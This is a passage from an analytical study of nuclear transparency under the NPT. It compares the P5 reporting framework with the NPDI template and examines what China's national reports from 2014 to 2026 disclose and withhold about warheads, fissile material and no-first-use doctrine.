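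The five did not agree on which figures to give. According to Tanaka's *Preparatory Committee for NPT Review Conference* (2014), the United States reported in 2014 that its stockpile was 309 warheads smaller than four years earlier, and Britain declared fewer than 225 warheads. China gave no number. The British and French figures are upper limits, so they don't show changes below those limits. France's statement that it had fewer than 300 warheads would have stayed true if its stockpile had grown from 250 to 290.

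They did not agree on units either. The French ceiling covers all of France's warheads, but the American stockpile figure leaves out retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, so the two totals are not directly comparable. *Next Steps in Increasing Transparency of Nuclear Warhead and Fissile Material Stocks* (Mian and Glaser, 2014) notes that the United States had put the number of these retired warheads at "several thousand" the year before.

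The headings have no cut-off date, so one government can count its weapons in September and another in March. Action 21 also encouraged the five to decide how often to report, but the Beijing statement welcoming the framework doesn't mention an interval. The framework also gives other governments no way to question the five about their reports.

Eight years later the reports still differed in the same ways. Hartwell compared the five reports submitted to the 2022 review conference and found that their structures were almost identical but their contents were very different. The United States gave a stockpile total, cumulative dismantlement figures, and quantities of fissile material. Britain and France again gave upper limits for their warheads. Russia referred to treaty ceilings instead of giving a national total, a method that has had no basis since New START expired. It also omitted the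 heading for other issues.

The British report shows that a government can follow the headings and still leave out information it has already published. In 2014 Mian and Glaser listed Britain and the United States as having declared their stocks of fissile material. Britain's 2022 report mentioned its moratorium on producing such material for weapons but didn't give the size of its stocks.

Mukhatzhanova and the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative (NPDI), a group of twelve non-nuclear states, disagreed about whether the five had done what Action 21 encouraged them to do. Mukhatzhanova credited them with agreeing on a standard form and starting to use it. The NPDI pointed out that the five's 2014 and 2015 reports cite a "common framework" and never the "standard reporting form" named in the action. The NPDI has the better case if the purpose of a form is to let readers compare the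 answers.

### The rival template

The NPDI already had its own form when the five agreed on their headings. It drafted a disarmament reporting form in 2011, drawing on earlier proposals by Japan, Australia and New Zealand, and added detail in 2012. Mukhatzhanova reports that the nuclear-weapon states reacted guardedly but eventually took the proposal into account in their own talks.

| Subject | P5 common reporting framework | NPDI disarmament form |
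|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Own heading, free text | Role of nuclear weapons in security concepts, doctrines and policies |
| Promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states | No heading; France put them under doctrine | Policy on these assurances |
| Warheads | Part of a wider heading; number optional | Number, types and status |
| Delivery systems | Part of the same heading; number optional | Number, types and status |
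| Dismantlement | Part of the same heading; number optional | Weapons and delivery systems dismantled |
| Fissile material | No heading; France put it under arms control | Amount produced, and amount declared surplus to military needs |
| Risk of nuclear use | No heading | Measures to reduce the risk |
| Non-proliferation and peaceful uses | Ten headings | Not covered until a new template in 2017 |
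| Interval | None | Regular reports, ideally every year |

A government could report everything in the right-hand column under the P5 headings, and the United States has reported much of it. The difference between the forms matters most when a government would rather not answer. It would have to leave a visible blank next to the number of warheads on the NPDI form, but under the P5 headings it can write several paragraphs on arms control with no visible gap.

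Supporters want the stricter form because reports are the main evidence other members have of whether the five are disarming. Non-nuclear members must open their nuclear activities to IAEA inspectors, but no comparable body assesses the five's disarmament. In a 2023 working paper, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative argued that standard forms give members baselines for measuring progress. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six non-nuclear states including Ireland, Brazil and South Africa, called the five's reports "inconsistent and patchy" and wanted to add benchmarks.

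The non-nuclear states have not set much of an example. Mukhatzhanova found that the share of NPT members reporting never rose above 9 percent between 2010 and 2015. Hartwell counted 41 reports from non-nuclear states at the 2022 conference, only five of which used the NPDI template. Over the whole review cycle, non-nuclear states' reports ranged from one page to 44. This makes it easier for the five nuclear-weapon states to treat the template as the project of a small group, though it does not excuse them, since their arsenals are the reason for the reports.

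### Proposals to question the five

After 2022 the non-nuclear states pushed harder for the five to discuss their reports in public. A working group on the treaty's review process met for five days in July 2023, and its chair then published recommendations, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints. The chair proposed that the five submit their reports three months before a meeting and that other states send questions one month before it. The discussion would have two plenary meetings at the second preparatory session and one at the review conference.

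The chair also wanted to add figures to the existing P5 headings. Each of the five states would report how many warheads it had, whether they were strategic or non-strategic, and whether they were deployed, along with its delivery vehicles, modernisation plans and amount of military fissile material. The proposal kept Action 21's exception for national security, so a government could still have declined to answer. The P5 glossary would have given little help in completing the form because it defines neither "deployed" nor "non-strategic".

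The chair issued these recommendations without claiming that states agreed with them, and the preparatory committee did not adopt them. Hartwell nevertheless finds that non-nuclear states came to share several expectations over the following sessions. They wanted more detail on arsenals, doctrine and fissile material, and two reports from each P5 state in every review cycle. They disagreed about when the reports should come and how much they themselves should report.

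That last question caused a dispute in 2025. The NPDI presented a new template with different requirements for three groups: the five nuclear-weapon states, non-nuclear states with advanced nuclear capabilities, and all other members. Some states also wanted fuller reports from American allies that host nuclear weapons or rely on them for protection. The NPT has only two categories of members, and the United States objected that such demands could create a third. It was objecting to extra duties for its allies, and has usually been the most forthcoming of the five in its own reports.

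France and Britain made smaller concessions. Britain's 2022 report followed the P5 headings but noted which action in the 2010 Action Plan each measure was meant to fulfil, citing about two dozen actions in all. At a side event in 2025, France handed out a document that matched the plan's commitments to passages in its national report, though France insisted that the plan was not meant as a reporting framework. Britain included a similar document as an annex to its 2026 report.

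Hartwell, whose study the British government funded, regards these cross-references as the most realistic way forward because they leave the common framework alone and don't require governments to reveal anything they consider sensitive. He argues that the framework has lasted because it is flexible. He is probably right about what the five will accept. The cross-references help readers see which commitments a government has addressed, but a government could link a paragraph to each of the 64 actions without adding any figures to its report.

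The European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) urged Britain, then coordinating the P5 process, to seek common ground among the five on fuller reports and more interactive dialogue. It describes their private exchanges on doctrine as largely formal presentations, which do little to test how one state interprets another's forces. Answering questions from the other members face to face in public would therefore have gone beyond what the five were doing among themselves.

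The proposal came closest to adoption at the 2026 review conference. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the draft outcome document provided for "structured, in-person discussions and exchanges of views" on the five states' national reports at the next review conference. That wording is weaker than the 2023 recommendations because it sets no deadline for written questions and does not specify what the reports must contain. The first discussion would also have been five years away.

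The five had worked together to remove more specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The provision on discussing their reports survived, which suggests that they would have accepted it, but the conference failed to reach consensus, so none of them had to confirm this. On 21 May, the day before the conference ended, the United States, France and Britain issued a joint statement encouraging all five to hold talks on strategic stability and "promote mutual transparency". Those talks would be among the nuclear-weapon states, whereas the lost provision would have let the other members take part in the discussion. Those members can propose it again when the next preparatory committee meets in 2028.

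## What China's reports disclose, what they withhold and why

The other NPT members do not yet have a formal chance to question the five nuclear-weapon states, so they have to judge each government by what it chooses to write. China's latest national report, from April 2026, has more than 80 numbered paragraphs and gives the capacity of the country's nuclear power stations to the nearest 10,000 kilowatts, but it contains no figure for nuclear weapons.

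### Reports from 2000 to 2026

The Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations enclosed a national report with its *Letter dated 1 May 2000 from the Permanent Mission* (2000) for the review conference then in session. That conference then encouraged every party to report regularly. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) cited this request and began with a chapter on non-proliferation, whereas the headings that the P5 later agreed put disarmament first.

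China's State Council Information Office counted six national reports in its white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), so the April 2026 report should be the seventh. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs introduced one of the six, apparently at the 2019 preparatory session, as a "comprehensive description of China's achievements in honoring its NPT commitments". China submitted the 23-page *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2021) for the conference then due in January 2022.

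The changes are easiest to see by comparing China's first report under the common headings with its latest. The first is *تنفيذ معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2014), the title of the UN's Arabic edition. The latest is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

| Subject | 2014 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the force | Extremely limited, at the minimum that national security requires | At the minimum that national security requires, and "nowhere near" the American or Russian force |
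| Purpose of the weapons | Solely defence against nuclear attack | Deterring nuclear use or threats, and maintaining "national strategic security" |
| Modernisation | Solely for safety, security, reliability and effectiveness | The same aims, with better early warning, command, missile penetration, rapid response and survivability |
| Alert level in normal times | Moderate | Moderate |
| No first use | A genuine disarmament measure | "The most practical measure of transparency" |
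| Research on verification | Warhead authentication, information barriers, monitoring of dismantlement, custody of stored parts | Long-term studies of concepts, methods and procedures |

In 2014 China attributed its policy of keeping a small arsenal to the state's founders. It recalled that Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai had planned to make only a few atomic bombs, because the weapons would eventually become scrap and a large stock would burden the country. It also traced no first use to Chinese military tradition, including Sun Tzu's idea of defeating an enemy without fighting. In 2026 China left out the founders and Sun Tzu, and instead quoted Xi Jinping's calls to abolish nuclear weapons.

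The passage on Mao and Zhou would have been awkward by 2026, though China may have had other reasons for changing it. The Arms Control Association puts the Chinese arsenal at 240 warheads in 2011. Independent estimates in the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group's *Update to the 2023 report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2025), written for members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, put it at about 600 by the beginning of 2025. The new wording on size also allows for more growth. China's force could grow too large to be called extremely limited, but at 1,200 warheads it would arguably still be nowhere near the size of the American one.

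China also became vaguer about verification. In 2014 it named the techniques its scientists were studying, including information barriers, a term the P5 glossary didn't define until 2022. It said it had made significant progress and had discussed the work at P5 conferences. By 2026 it referred only to long and deep study of verification in general, and added that states should not develop verification measures "away from the specific treaties".

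China used to describe its no-first-use pledge as a disarmament measure, which made it a contribution under Article VI of the NPT. It now describes the same pledge as a transparency measure, so the pledge also serves as an answer to governments that ask for numbers.

### The report of April 2026

Most of the chapter on disarmament is about doctrine. China pledges not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and never to use them against states or regions that don't have them. It calls nuclear weapons a means of deterrence and says that using them to fight a war would be "unrealistic and extremely dangerous". It also says it has no nuclear weapons abroad and protects no other country with them.

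China describes its nuclear command only briefly but is fairly clear about who decides. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, controls the nuclear force through a short and highly centralised chain of command. The force keeps a "moderate" level of alert in normal times. If another country threatens China with nuclear weapons, the commission orders a higher alert level to prepare a counterstrike. If China suffers a nuclear attack, the force strikes back.

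China does not define "moderate". A general in another country would want to know whether the warheads are on the missiles, how many units are ready to fire and how long a launch would take. According to the Arms Control Association, analysts think China stores most of its warheads under central control in peacetime, while some missile battalions take turns at "high alert duty". "Moderate" could describe that arrangement or one in which many more missiles were ready.

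The closest thing to a description of the force is a list of five missiles that China paraded in Beijing on 3 September 2025. They are the air-launched JingLei-1, the submarine-launched JuLang-3 and three land-based missiles: the DongFeng-61, a new type of DongFeng-31 and the liquid-fuelled DongFeng-5C. China says that the parade presented its land, sea and air forces as a "nuclear triad" for the first time. The list adds a little transparency about the force, because it officially confirms that the air-launched missile is part of it. It omits the missiles' ranges, quantities and bases, and the number of warheads each one carries.

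China also describes taking ambassadors and other senior representatives of nearly 20 countries to the 816 nuclear facility in Chongqing during a seminar in March 2026. Construction of the plant stopped when it was 85 percent complete, and China offers this as evidence of restraint. The visitors could see that China had abandoned a large and expensive project, but they could not learn from an unfinished plant how much weapons material China had made elsewhere. By contrast, France's 2014 report described the dismantling of a plant that had enriched uranium for French weapons.

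Notices of missile launches are more useful, because other states can check them against what their satellites and radars detect. China and Russia agreed in 2009 to notify each other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches, and in 2020 extended the agreement for ten years. China also notified the United States, Russia and other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The report mentions no similar agreement with Washington, so China apparently notified the United States voluntarily and need not do so again.

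The chapters on non-proliferation and peaceful uses are far more exact. China has offered 30 nuclear facilities for IAEA safeguards. It has finished 10 of the 11 monitoring stations it undertook to build for the nuclear test-ban treaty, and it gives the codes of the certified ones. At the end of 2025 it had 59 power reactors operating, with a total capacity of 62.48 million kilowatts. It irradiates 1.73 million tonnes of farm products and food a year, and in 2024 it gave the IAEA security equipment worth 490,000 euros.

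These chapters show that the ministry can collect figures from a large nuclear bureaucracy and publish them when the government wants to. But China selected the facilities on the safeguards list, so the list doesn't help readers estimate the military programme.

China also uses the headings to criticise other governments, which the common framework permits. It opens the report by attacking a "certain country" that it calls the biggest source of instability. Under "other related issues" it condemns Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme. Elsewhere it objects to the transfer of nuclear-powered submarines to Australia and to a Japanese official's remark that Japan should have nuclear weapons.

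### What the reports leave out

The 2026 report doesn't disclose how many warheads or launchers China has, how much uranium and plutonium it holds for weapons, whether it is producing material for weapons now, or what force it plans to have.

Instead of giving a warhead total, China says that it keeps its force at the minimum level that national security requires. Tanaka quoted nearly the same phrase from the 2014 report. China says it has "continuously assessed challenges in the external security environment" to judge what it needs, so the minimum rises whenever the government thinks the threat has grown. The minimum could be 250 warheads in one year and 1,000 in another, and no outsider could show that either force exceeded it.

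The omission on fissile material is easier to see because China is explicit about nuclear testing, stating that it has kept to its moratorium. In the same part of the report, it supports negotiating a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, but says nothing about its own production in the meantime. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, notes that China has declared no moratorium on production and that its civilian plants have raised suspicions of military use. China could address the first point with a single sentence in its report.

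The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *2015 NPT Monitoring Report* found that China, in its first report under the common headings, described its doctrine at length but gave no specifics about its arsenal. China's other official publications have not filled the gap. The last defence white paper that China lists is from 2019. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control*, the white paper's only disclosure about the nuclear and missile forces was that the DF-26 missile had entered service.

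China came close to disclosing the size of its arsenal in 2004, when it stated that it had the smallest of the five nuclear-weapon states, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Transparency and the Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan*. The statement was informative because Britain and France would later publish upper limits on theirs. In 2026 China compared its force only with those of the United States and Russia. If independent estimates are even roughly right, it could no longer have claimed to have fewer warheads than Britain or France.

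### What the other four disclose

The other four nuclear-weapon states differ in how much they disclose, and several have become more secretive. The dates in the table matter because a government may not have updated a figure it once published.

| State | Warheads | Deployed forces and delivery systems | Weapons uranium and plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Stockpile total for September 2023, changes since 1945, and dismantlements from 1994 to 2023 | New START totals for March 2023; none published in 2024 | Quantities in its 2022 report |
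| Russia | No national total; treaty ceilings in its 2022 report | New START totals for September 2022; none since | No declared stock as of 2014 |
| United Kingdom | Upper limit in its 2022 report | Ended figures for its operational stockpile and deployed warheads in 2021 | Declared by 2014; no amount in its 2022 report |
| France | Upper limit in its 2022 report | Some aggregate figures by 2014 | No amount in its 2014 report |
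| China | No figure | Names of five missiles in its 2026 report | No figure |

The United States declared its stockpile total in July 2024. In a February 2025 report, the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group judged the United States more open about its stockpile than the other nuclear-armed states, none of which had given a significant update in the previous year. But the first Trump administration had refused to release the figure in 2019 and 2020. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the American and British changes as a return towards Cold War secrecy.

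The French ceiling should also be read with care, because it dates from 2022 and may not describe France's future arsenal. In an April 2026 commentary published by the European Leadership Network, the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang notes that France has signalled plans to strengthen its nuclear forces.

China is therefore right that the other four share no common standard that it alone refuses to meet. Russia also declines to publish a total. But under New START, Russia exchanged detailed data with the United States until February 2023 and admitted American inspectors until the pandemic halted their visits in March 2020. China has never had such an arrangement. Hiroshima for Peace ranks China as the least transparent of the five about capabilities, and the table supports that ranking.

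American diplomats raised the contrast at the preparatory session of May 2025, noting that their government had disclosed its numbers twice in four years. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied in its *Statement on Strengthening the Review Process Specific Issues* (2025) that China "doesn't have over 5,000 nuclear weapons to display" and would not compete in such comparisons. This was a good debating point about the size of the American arsenal, but it didn't explain why a country with fewer weapons should not state how many it has.

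### Transparency by choice

China has kept the main elements of its nuclear transparency doctrine since at least 2014. It holds that openness should be voluntary, increase trust between states, and take account of each country's security. It also holds that each government should decide what to disclose based on its "national conditions", and that transparency should respect "undiminished security for all", meaning that no step should leave any state less safe.

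In its white paper of November 2025, China's State Council Information Office argues that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance" in the present security situation. The office cites China's defensive strategy and no-first-use pledge but doesn't otherwise explain why it ranks this kind of transparency first. A defender of the ranking could argue that a country with few warheads and a policy of striking first may frighten its neighbours more than a country with many warheads and a no-first-use policy. On that view, a government that wants to reduce fear should explain when it would use its weapons.

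This argument has some merit. Other states can learn very little from British and French warhead ceilings about when either government would fire, and France deliberately leaves its conditions vague. *Truth or Dare* (Oliker, Stärk and colleagues, 2023) explains that nuclear-armed states generally combine openness and ambiguity to deter one another. China is open about when it would use its weapons and ambiguous about how many it has, while the three Western states tend to be more open about numbers than about when they would use them.

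Action 21 of the 2010 Action Plan also firmly supports the voluntary principle, but China has more difficulty with the rest of that action, which asks for a "standard reporting form". In a working paper of 25 April 2025, *Give Full Play to the Role of the NPT in Promoting Peace*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for full implementation of the 2010 Action Plan. Two weeks later China opposed a "standard reporting template", arguing that it would strengthen some countries and harm the security of others.

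China maintains that the common framework already serves as the reporting form. In May 2025 it proposed that the five states keep using the framework and voluntarily negotiate how often to report, which would at least settle a question the Action Plan left open. At the 2026 review conference it again objected to uniform rules, and the Chinese Delegation (2026) argued that there is "no one size fits all answer" on transparency because the five differ in forces, policies and surroundings.

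That argument is weaker because China does not reject regular numerical reporting in general. In its white paper, China says that it has sent the UN a report on its military spending every year since 2007 and that it is open about the scale and structure of its defence budget. A spending total would help an enemy less than a list of missile bases would, but a warhead total is also much less revealing than such a list, and China has not explained in its reports why disclosing that total would be dangerous.

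China also warns that disclosing "security-sensitive information" can harm non-proliferation and nuclear security. Warhead designs could help another country build a bomb, and thieves or saboteurs might attack storage sites if they knew the locations. It is hard to see how publishing a country's total number of warheads would do similar harm. The United States published its total in 2024, and China's reports give no example of harm that followed.

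### Whether a smaller force needs secrecy

The most serious argument for concealment is military. A country that promises not to use nuclear weapons first needs enough of them to survive a first strike so that it can retaliate. If it has few, uncertainty about their number and location helps protect them. China makes this argument mostly by implication, when it says that equal transparency for unequal forces would reinforce "the strategic advantages of some countries".

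The number of missiles alone can matter. Suppose an attacker expects to destroy nine missiles out of ten and has defences that can stop 20 of the rest. If the defending country has 100 missiles, 10 would survive and the defences would stop them all. If it has 300, 30 would survive and 10 would get through. If the country really has 100 but the attacker thinks it may have 300, the uncertainty could prevent an attack, and publishing the true figure would remove that protection.

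If the country instead has 600 missiles, 60 would survive an attack and 40 would reach their targets. No sane government would accept that retaliation, and knowing the exact total would not make an attack more attractive. On this reasoning, the case for hiding the number weakens as the force grows.

The British and French examples support the same conclusion. Both countries have published ceilings, and both have had smaller arsenals than the one analysts now attribute to China. China could reply that they are American allies and that it has no comparable protector. It could also point to Britain's decision in 2021 to stop publishing operational numbers, which suggests that the British government, too, sees military value in uncertainty.

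China mainly replies that the threat it faces has grown along with its force. Jiang writes that China is modernising because other nuclear-weapon states have eroded the credibility of its second strike, and the 2026 report treats missile defence as closely tied to disarmament. The example partly supports this concern. If the attacker's defences could stop 60 missiles instead of 20, a country with 600 would be back in the position of the country with 100. American defences may never work that well, but Chinese planners probably don't want to rely on that.

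According to the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group, China is building three new silo fields, and only some of the silos seem to hold missiles. An attacker can find silos from space but can't easily tell which are loaded, so it may have to aim at all of them. A published count of China's land-based missiles would help the attacker work out how many silos were empty, which would be a good reason to withhold that count. It is a weaker reason to withhold a total for all warheads, including those for submarines and bombers and those in reserve, because nobody could work out the number of loaded silos from that total alone.

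Secrecy also has drawbacks for China. American planners already use their own estimate of its arsenal. The US Department of Defense estimated that China had more than 600 warheads by mid-2024, about 100 more than a year before. Hiding the real number protects China only to the extent that this estimate is wrong. If the estimate is too high, China's silence encourages the United States to arm against weapons that do not exist. In June 2024 a White House official warned that the United States might need to deploy more warheads unless the trajectory of "adversary arsenals" changed.

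A published total wouldn't necessarily calm anyone, and it might strengthen the same calls in Washington if it confirmed that China had doubled its force. Some indication of where the growth will stop would help more, but China offers only the promise that it will never join an arms race. Jiang suggests that the five should explain their changes of policy and separate necessary modernisation from overreaction. That is a sensible test, but other governments cannot apply it to China because it has told them why it is expanding, but not by how much.

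The argument for concealment weakens as China's arsenal grows. China still has reason to hide where its missiles are and perhaps which silos are loaded, but it has much less reason to hide the approximate size of that arsenal, a planned ceiling, or whether factories are making more plutonium.

### Disarmament first

China also wants the United States and Russia to make large, verifiable and legally binding cuts before other nuclear-weapon states join in. It refuses three-way talks with them because it considers such talks neither fair nor realistic at this stage. It also insists that transparency, reporting and accountability "cannot replace nuclear disarmament".

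Many non-nuclear states agree with China that the states with the largest arsenals have a duty to reduce them, but they do not conclude that states with smaller arsenals may leave them undeclared in the meantime. A government can publish its total number of weapons without scrapping any. Action 21 is also addressed to all five nuclear-weapon states, with no exemption for those that have fewer warheads.

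The complaint that reporting cannot replace disarmament is fair when a government polishes its reports while building more weapons. But the non-nuclear states that want better reports want them so they can see whether disarmament is happening. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative holds that transparency underpins the other two principles of disarmament, that cuts should be irreversible and that others should be able to verify them.

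China's own demands support their point. It asks the United States and Russia to reduce their arsenals "in a verifiable, irreversible and legally binding manner". Nobody can verify a reduction without knowing the starting number. If China later joined such a process, it would have to supply the kind of baseline it now declines to publish.

In May 2025, China argued that if other NPT members are going to review the reports of the five nuclear-weapon states, they should also review reports from American allies that rely on the "nuclear umbrella", meaning US protection with nuclear weapons. It said these allies influence where nuclear-weapon states deploy their weapons and how they plan to use them. China denied that reviewing the allies' reports would create a third category of NPT member, and said that reporting would not affect their non-nuclear status.

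The request is reasonable in itself, because Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye host American nuclear weapons, and other members have an interest in what those governments are doing about it. As a condition for reviewing China's report, however, it delays the review. The allies have no warheads of their own, so their reports would not reveal how many China has. China also objected to the committee that would host the review, and said that the method needed more discussion.

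China holds that verification belongs in particular treaties and should depend on the "purpose, scope and nature" of each one, rather than follow a universal system designed in advance. This makes technical sense, because the inspectors who counted reentry vehicles under New START would not have known what to look for without that treaty's counting rules. China accepts outside monitoring where an agreement provides for it, as it does at its safeguarded facilities and test-ban stations.

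China will accept verification of its weapons only under a treaty, and it will join talks on such a treaty only after the two largest nuclear powers have made deep cuts. New START has expired without a successor, so under these conditions no one will verify China's warhead count for many years. As China would point out, Washington and Moscow could change this by resuming reductions, but China could also publish an approximate total without waiting for them.

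### Whether a pledge can count as transparency

China's claim that no first use is "the most practical measure of transparency" depends on what transparency means. NPT members have never agreed on a definition, as BASIC's *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT* (2026) observes. A statement of when a country would use its weapons fits the P5 glossary's definition, which centres on policy. An unsupported pledge does not meet the stricter definition used by Oliker and colleagues, which requires information to be "detailed, accurate, and verifiable" and to cover arsenals as well as strategies.

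American critics doubt the pledge itself. Jeffrey Fiedler, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), which advises Congress, compared it to China's earlier assurance that it would not militarise the islands it occupies in the South China Sea. The comparison is a little unfair, since a broken promise on one subject doesn't prove bad faith on another. But it illustrates a real problem. A state could break a promise about a future war just when other states most need it kept, and they would have no earlier warning.

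China replies that it has for decades kept its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, including under nuclear threats during the Cold War, and that its policy is the most stable and predictable of the five. China has never used nuclear weapons first, but one would expect that record whether or not the pledge controls Chinese planning. None of the other four has used a nuclear weapon since China's first test in 1964 either, although the United States, Britain and France never made such a promise and Russia dropped the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge in 1993.

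The pledge is still somewhat informative. China has repeated it in so many documents that abandoning it would be embarrassing, especially before the non-nuclear states whose support it seeks. Chinese officials also can't easily threaten to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis while the pledge stands. But these pressures might not restrain a government that believed it was losing a war.

Other states could partly check China's no-first-use pledge by looking at its nuclear forces. A country that intends only to strike second can store warheads apart from its missiles and take its time to launch. If it keeps many missiles ready to fire within minutes, its pledge is harder to believe. The 2026 report lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is improving. Both could help its forces survive an attack, but would also allow China to launch before any enemy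 warhead lands.

That possibility exposes a gap in the pledge. China says it will strike back when it "suffers a nuclear attack", but doesn't say whether the attack begins when a warhead explodes or when radar detects incoming missiles. If a radar warning were false, a Chinese launch in response would be a first use, though the commanders would believe they were keeping the pledge. A definition would help, but the P5 glossary doesn't include one.

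Jiang considers foreign scepticism about the pledge a pretext for refusing to discuss it. He reports that China's disarmament ambassador is willing to discuss a treaty on mutual no first use within the P5, including its definitions and verification. He adds that China could take a treaty to the UN General Assembly if the others keep refusing. The offer is worth testing because it is the only place where China has linked its preferred kind of transparency to possible verification. In such talks, the other four could ask how China stores its warheads, what "moderate" alert means and when it would consider itself under attack.

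## Whether the glossary and reports led to more openness

Many supporters of the glossary and the national reports expected these small steps to lead to much larger ones, like a no-first-use treaty with agreed definitions and verification. Most of what has happened in the more than ten years since the first glossary goes against that expectation.

### What the stepwise theory predicts

In *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, Hartwell and Spilman (2026) describe the theory as a gradual learning process in which governments try a limited measure, learn that it benefits them, and move on to another. The glossary initially raised hopes of such progress. When the five approved its work plan in June 2012, Reuters (2012) called it an arcane but necessary step that might "ultimately bring greater clarity" about China's arsenal and strategy. Rose Gottemoeller, who had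 negotiated New START for the United States, thought China's leadership of the talks was a good sign for predictability and mutual confidence.

The theory implies an order of steps, though it doesn't specify how long they should take. Officials who have agreed on easy terms should become able to define contested ones. Shared definitions should then make it easier to publish figures, because readers would know what the figures cover. Governments that are used to publishing totals should be more willing to exchange detailed data, and eventually to let others check it.

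| Predicted step | What happened from 2015 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deeper definitions | A second edition with a good chapter on verification, but still no entry for deterrence, strategic stability or no first use |
| Figures in national reports | None from China; Britain stopped publishing some of its operational numbers |
| Exchange of data | None among the five; Russia and the United States ended theirs in 2023 |
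| Outside checks | None on Chinese weapons; American and Russian inspections stopped in 2020 |

Only the prediction about definitions came even partly true. A defender could reply that the table sets too high a standard and that the first benefit of small steps is a habit of working together, for which there is better evidence.

### What the meetings produced

China became coordinator of the P5 process in July 2018 and restarted it after two years without a formal conference. Hoell and Persbo recount that by December it had convened two rounds of talks among ambassadors in Geneva, a meeting of heads of delegation, and a discussion of nuclear doctrines in New York. Officials at about the rank of deputy minister then met in Beijing for the formal conference on 30 January 2019.

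The Beijing conference produced the workplan, the second phase of the glossary, and a renewed promise from each government to submit a national report. The next day the five met academics, journalists and diplomats from some of the non-nuclear states. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, then briefed the Conference on Disarmament and called the briefing "a new attempt" at dialogue with other countries. In Li's account, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the five agreed to assess each other's intentions objectively, talk more about doctrine, and oppose the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Li did not mention any agreement to disclose numbers.

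The talks on doctrine were probably the most useful part of the workplan. Britain convened a session in New York in October 2019, for which the five shared their doctrines in advance. At the session they gave short statements and asked each other questions. They postponed the next session from November to January because one country's experts were unavailable, and still had not held it by July 2020. But in London that February they had agreed to continue the talks beyond the coming review conference, and the talks were among the few parts of the P5 process to survive Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

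The P5 endorsed the glossary's second edition in Paris in December 2021. Its verification chapter is the clearest success for the stepwise theory, because experts who began with fairly safe terms went on to define how two countries might inspect a warhead without revealing its secrets. Negotiators could use those definitions if the P5 ever discussed inspections, but no such talks have begun.

The leaders' statement of 3 January 2022 is the best-known result. In late 2019, experts at workshops run by the European Leadership Network and King's College London had urged the five to repeat Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's line that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Two years later, all five leaders affirmed it. They added that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression and prevent war, and that each government would strengthen its own measures against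 unauthorised or unintended use. Countryman complains that each of the five insisted on adding text that diluted the original sentence.

Non-nuclear states welcomed the statement with some reservations. The New Agenda Coalition called it "a necessary effort" to stabilise relations, but pointed out that the five governments were modernising their weapons. The coalition also objected to the suggestion that disarmament depends on a better security environment.

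The statement is good evidence that regular meetings can help five rivals agree on a principle. It is weaker evidence that the glossary or the reports helped, since it came from the talks on doctrine and risk. The leaders gave no figures and did not mention transparency or national reports. Nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine soon made other countries doubt the five states' existing promises.

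China became coordinator again in 2024. Liang, Kuramitsu and colleagues (2024) report in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that China announced this at the UN General Assembly on 4 September and said it would explore "feasible initiatives to reduce nuclear risks" on the basis of the leaders' statement. It also repeated its call for the five to conclude a no-first-use treaty or at least issue a political statement on the subject. Countryman wrote in March 2025 that China had circulated a paper on no first use but had not discussed its substance with the other four. The later report that China's disarmament ambassador is willing to discuss definitions and verification is more interesting for that reason, though other governments will want to see those discussions happen.

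The main public result of China's term was a meeting of experts on nuclear doctrines in Dubai on 4 December 2024. Six days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a five-sentence account, *China Chaired a P5 meeting on Nuclear Doctrines* (2024). The ministry called the discussion "candid" and said the participants agreed that it was timely for understanding each other's doctrines and avoiding miscalculation. It did not report what the participants had learned or mention any plan for a further document. The Dubai meeting is the only one from China's term in the James Martin Center's collection of P5 documents.

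The meeting was still worth holding. Countryman describes the working-level P5 meetings since 2022 as the only meaningful contact between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts. But China's term produced only a discussion among experts, less than the formal conference and workplan of its previous term in 2018 and 2019. This suggests that earlier steps did not make later ones easier.

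### What did not follow

China's national reports of 2014, 2021 and 2026 contain no warhead total. Its arsenal had grown to an estimated 600 warheads by the beginning of 2025, and the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group believed it was still growing. China has not joined the other four P5 states in declaring a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. In 2020, officials from Western P5 states asked Hoell and Persbo why it had not, if it did not intend a drastic increase in its arsenal.

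Other NPT members also tried to strengthen the reports through the 2023 working group. According to Hartwell and Spilman, China, Russia and Iran rejected the chair's recommendations, and the group has not met since.

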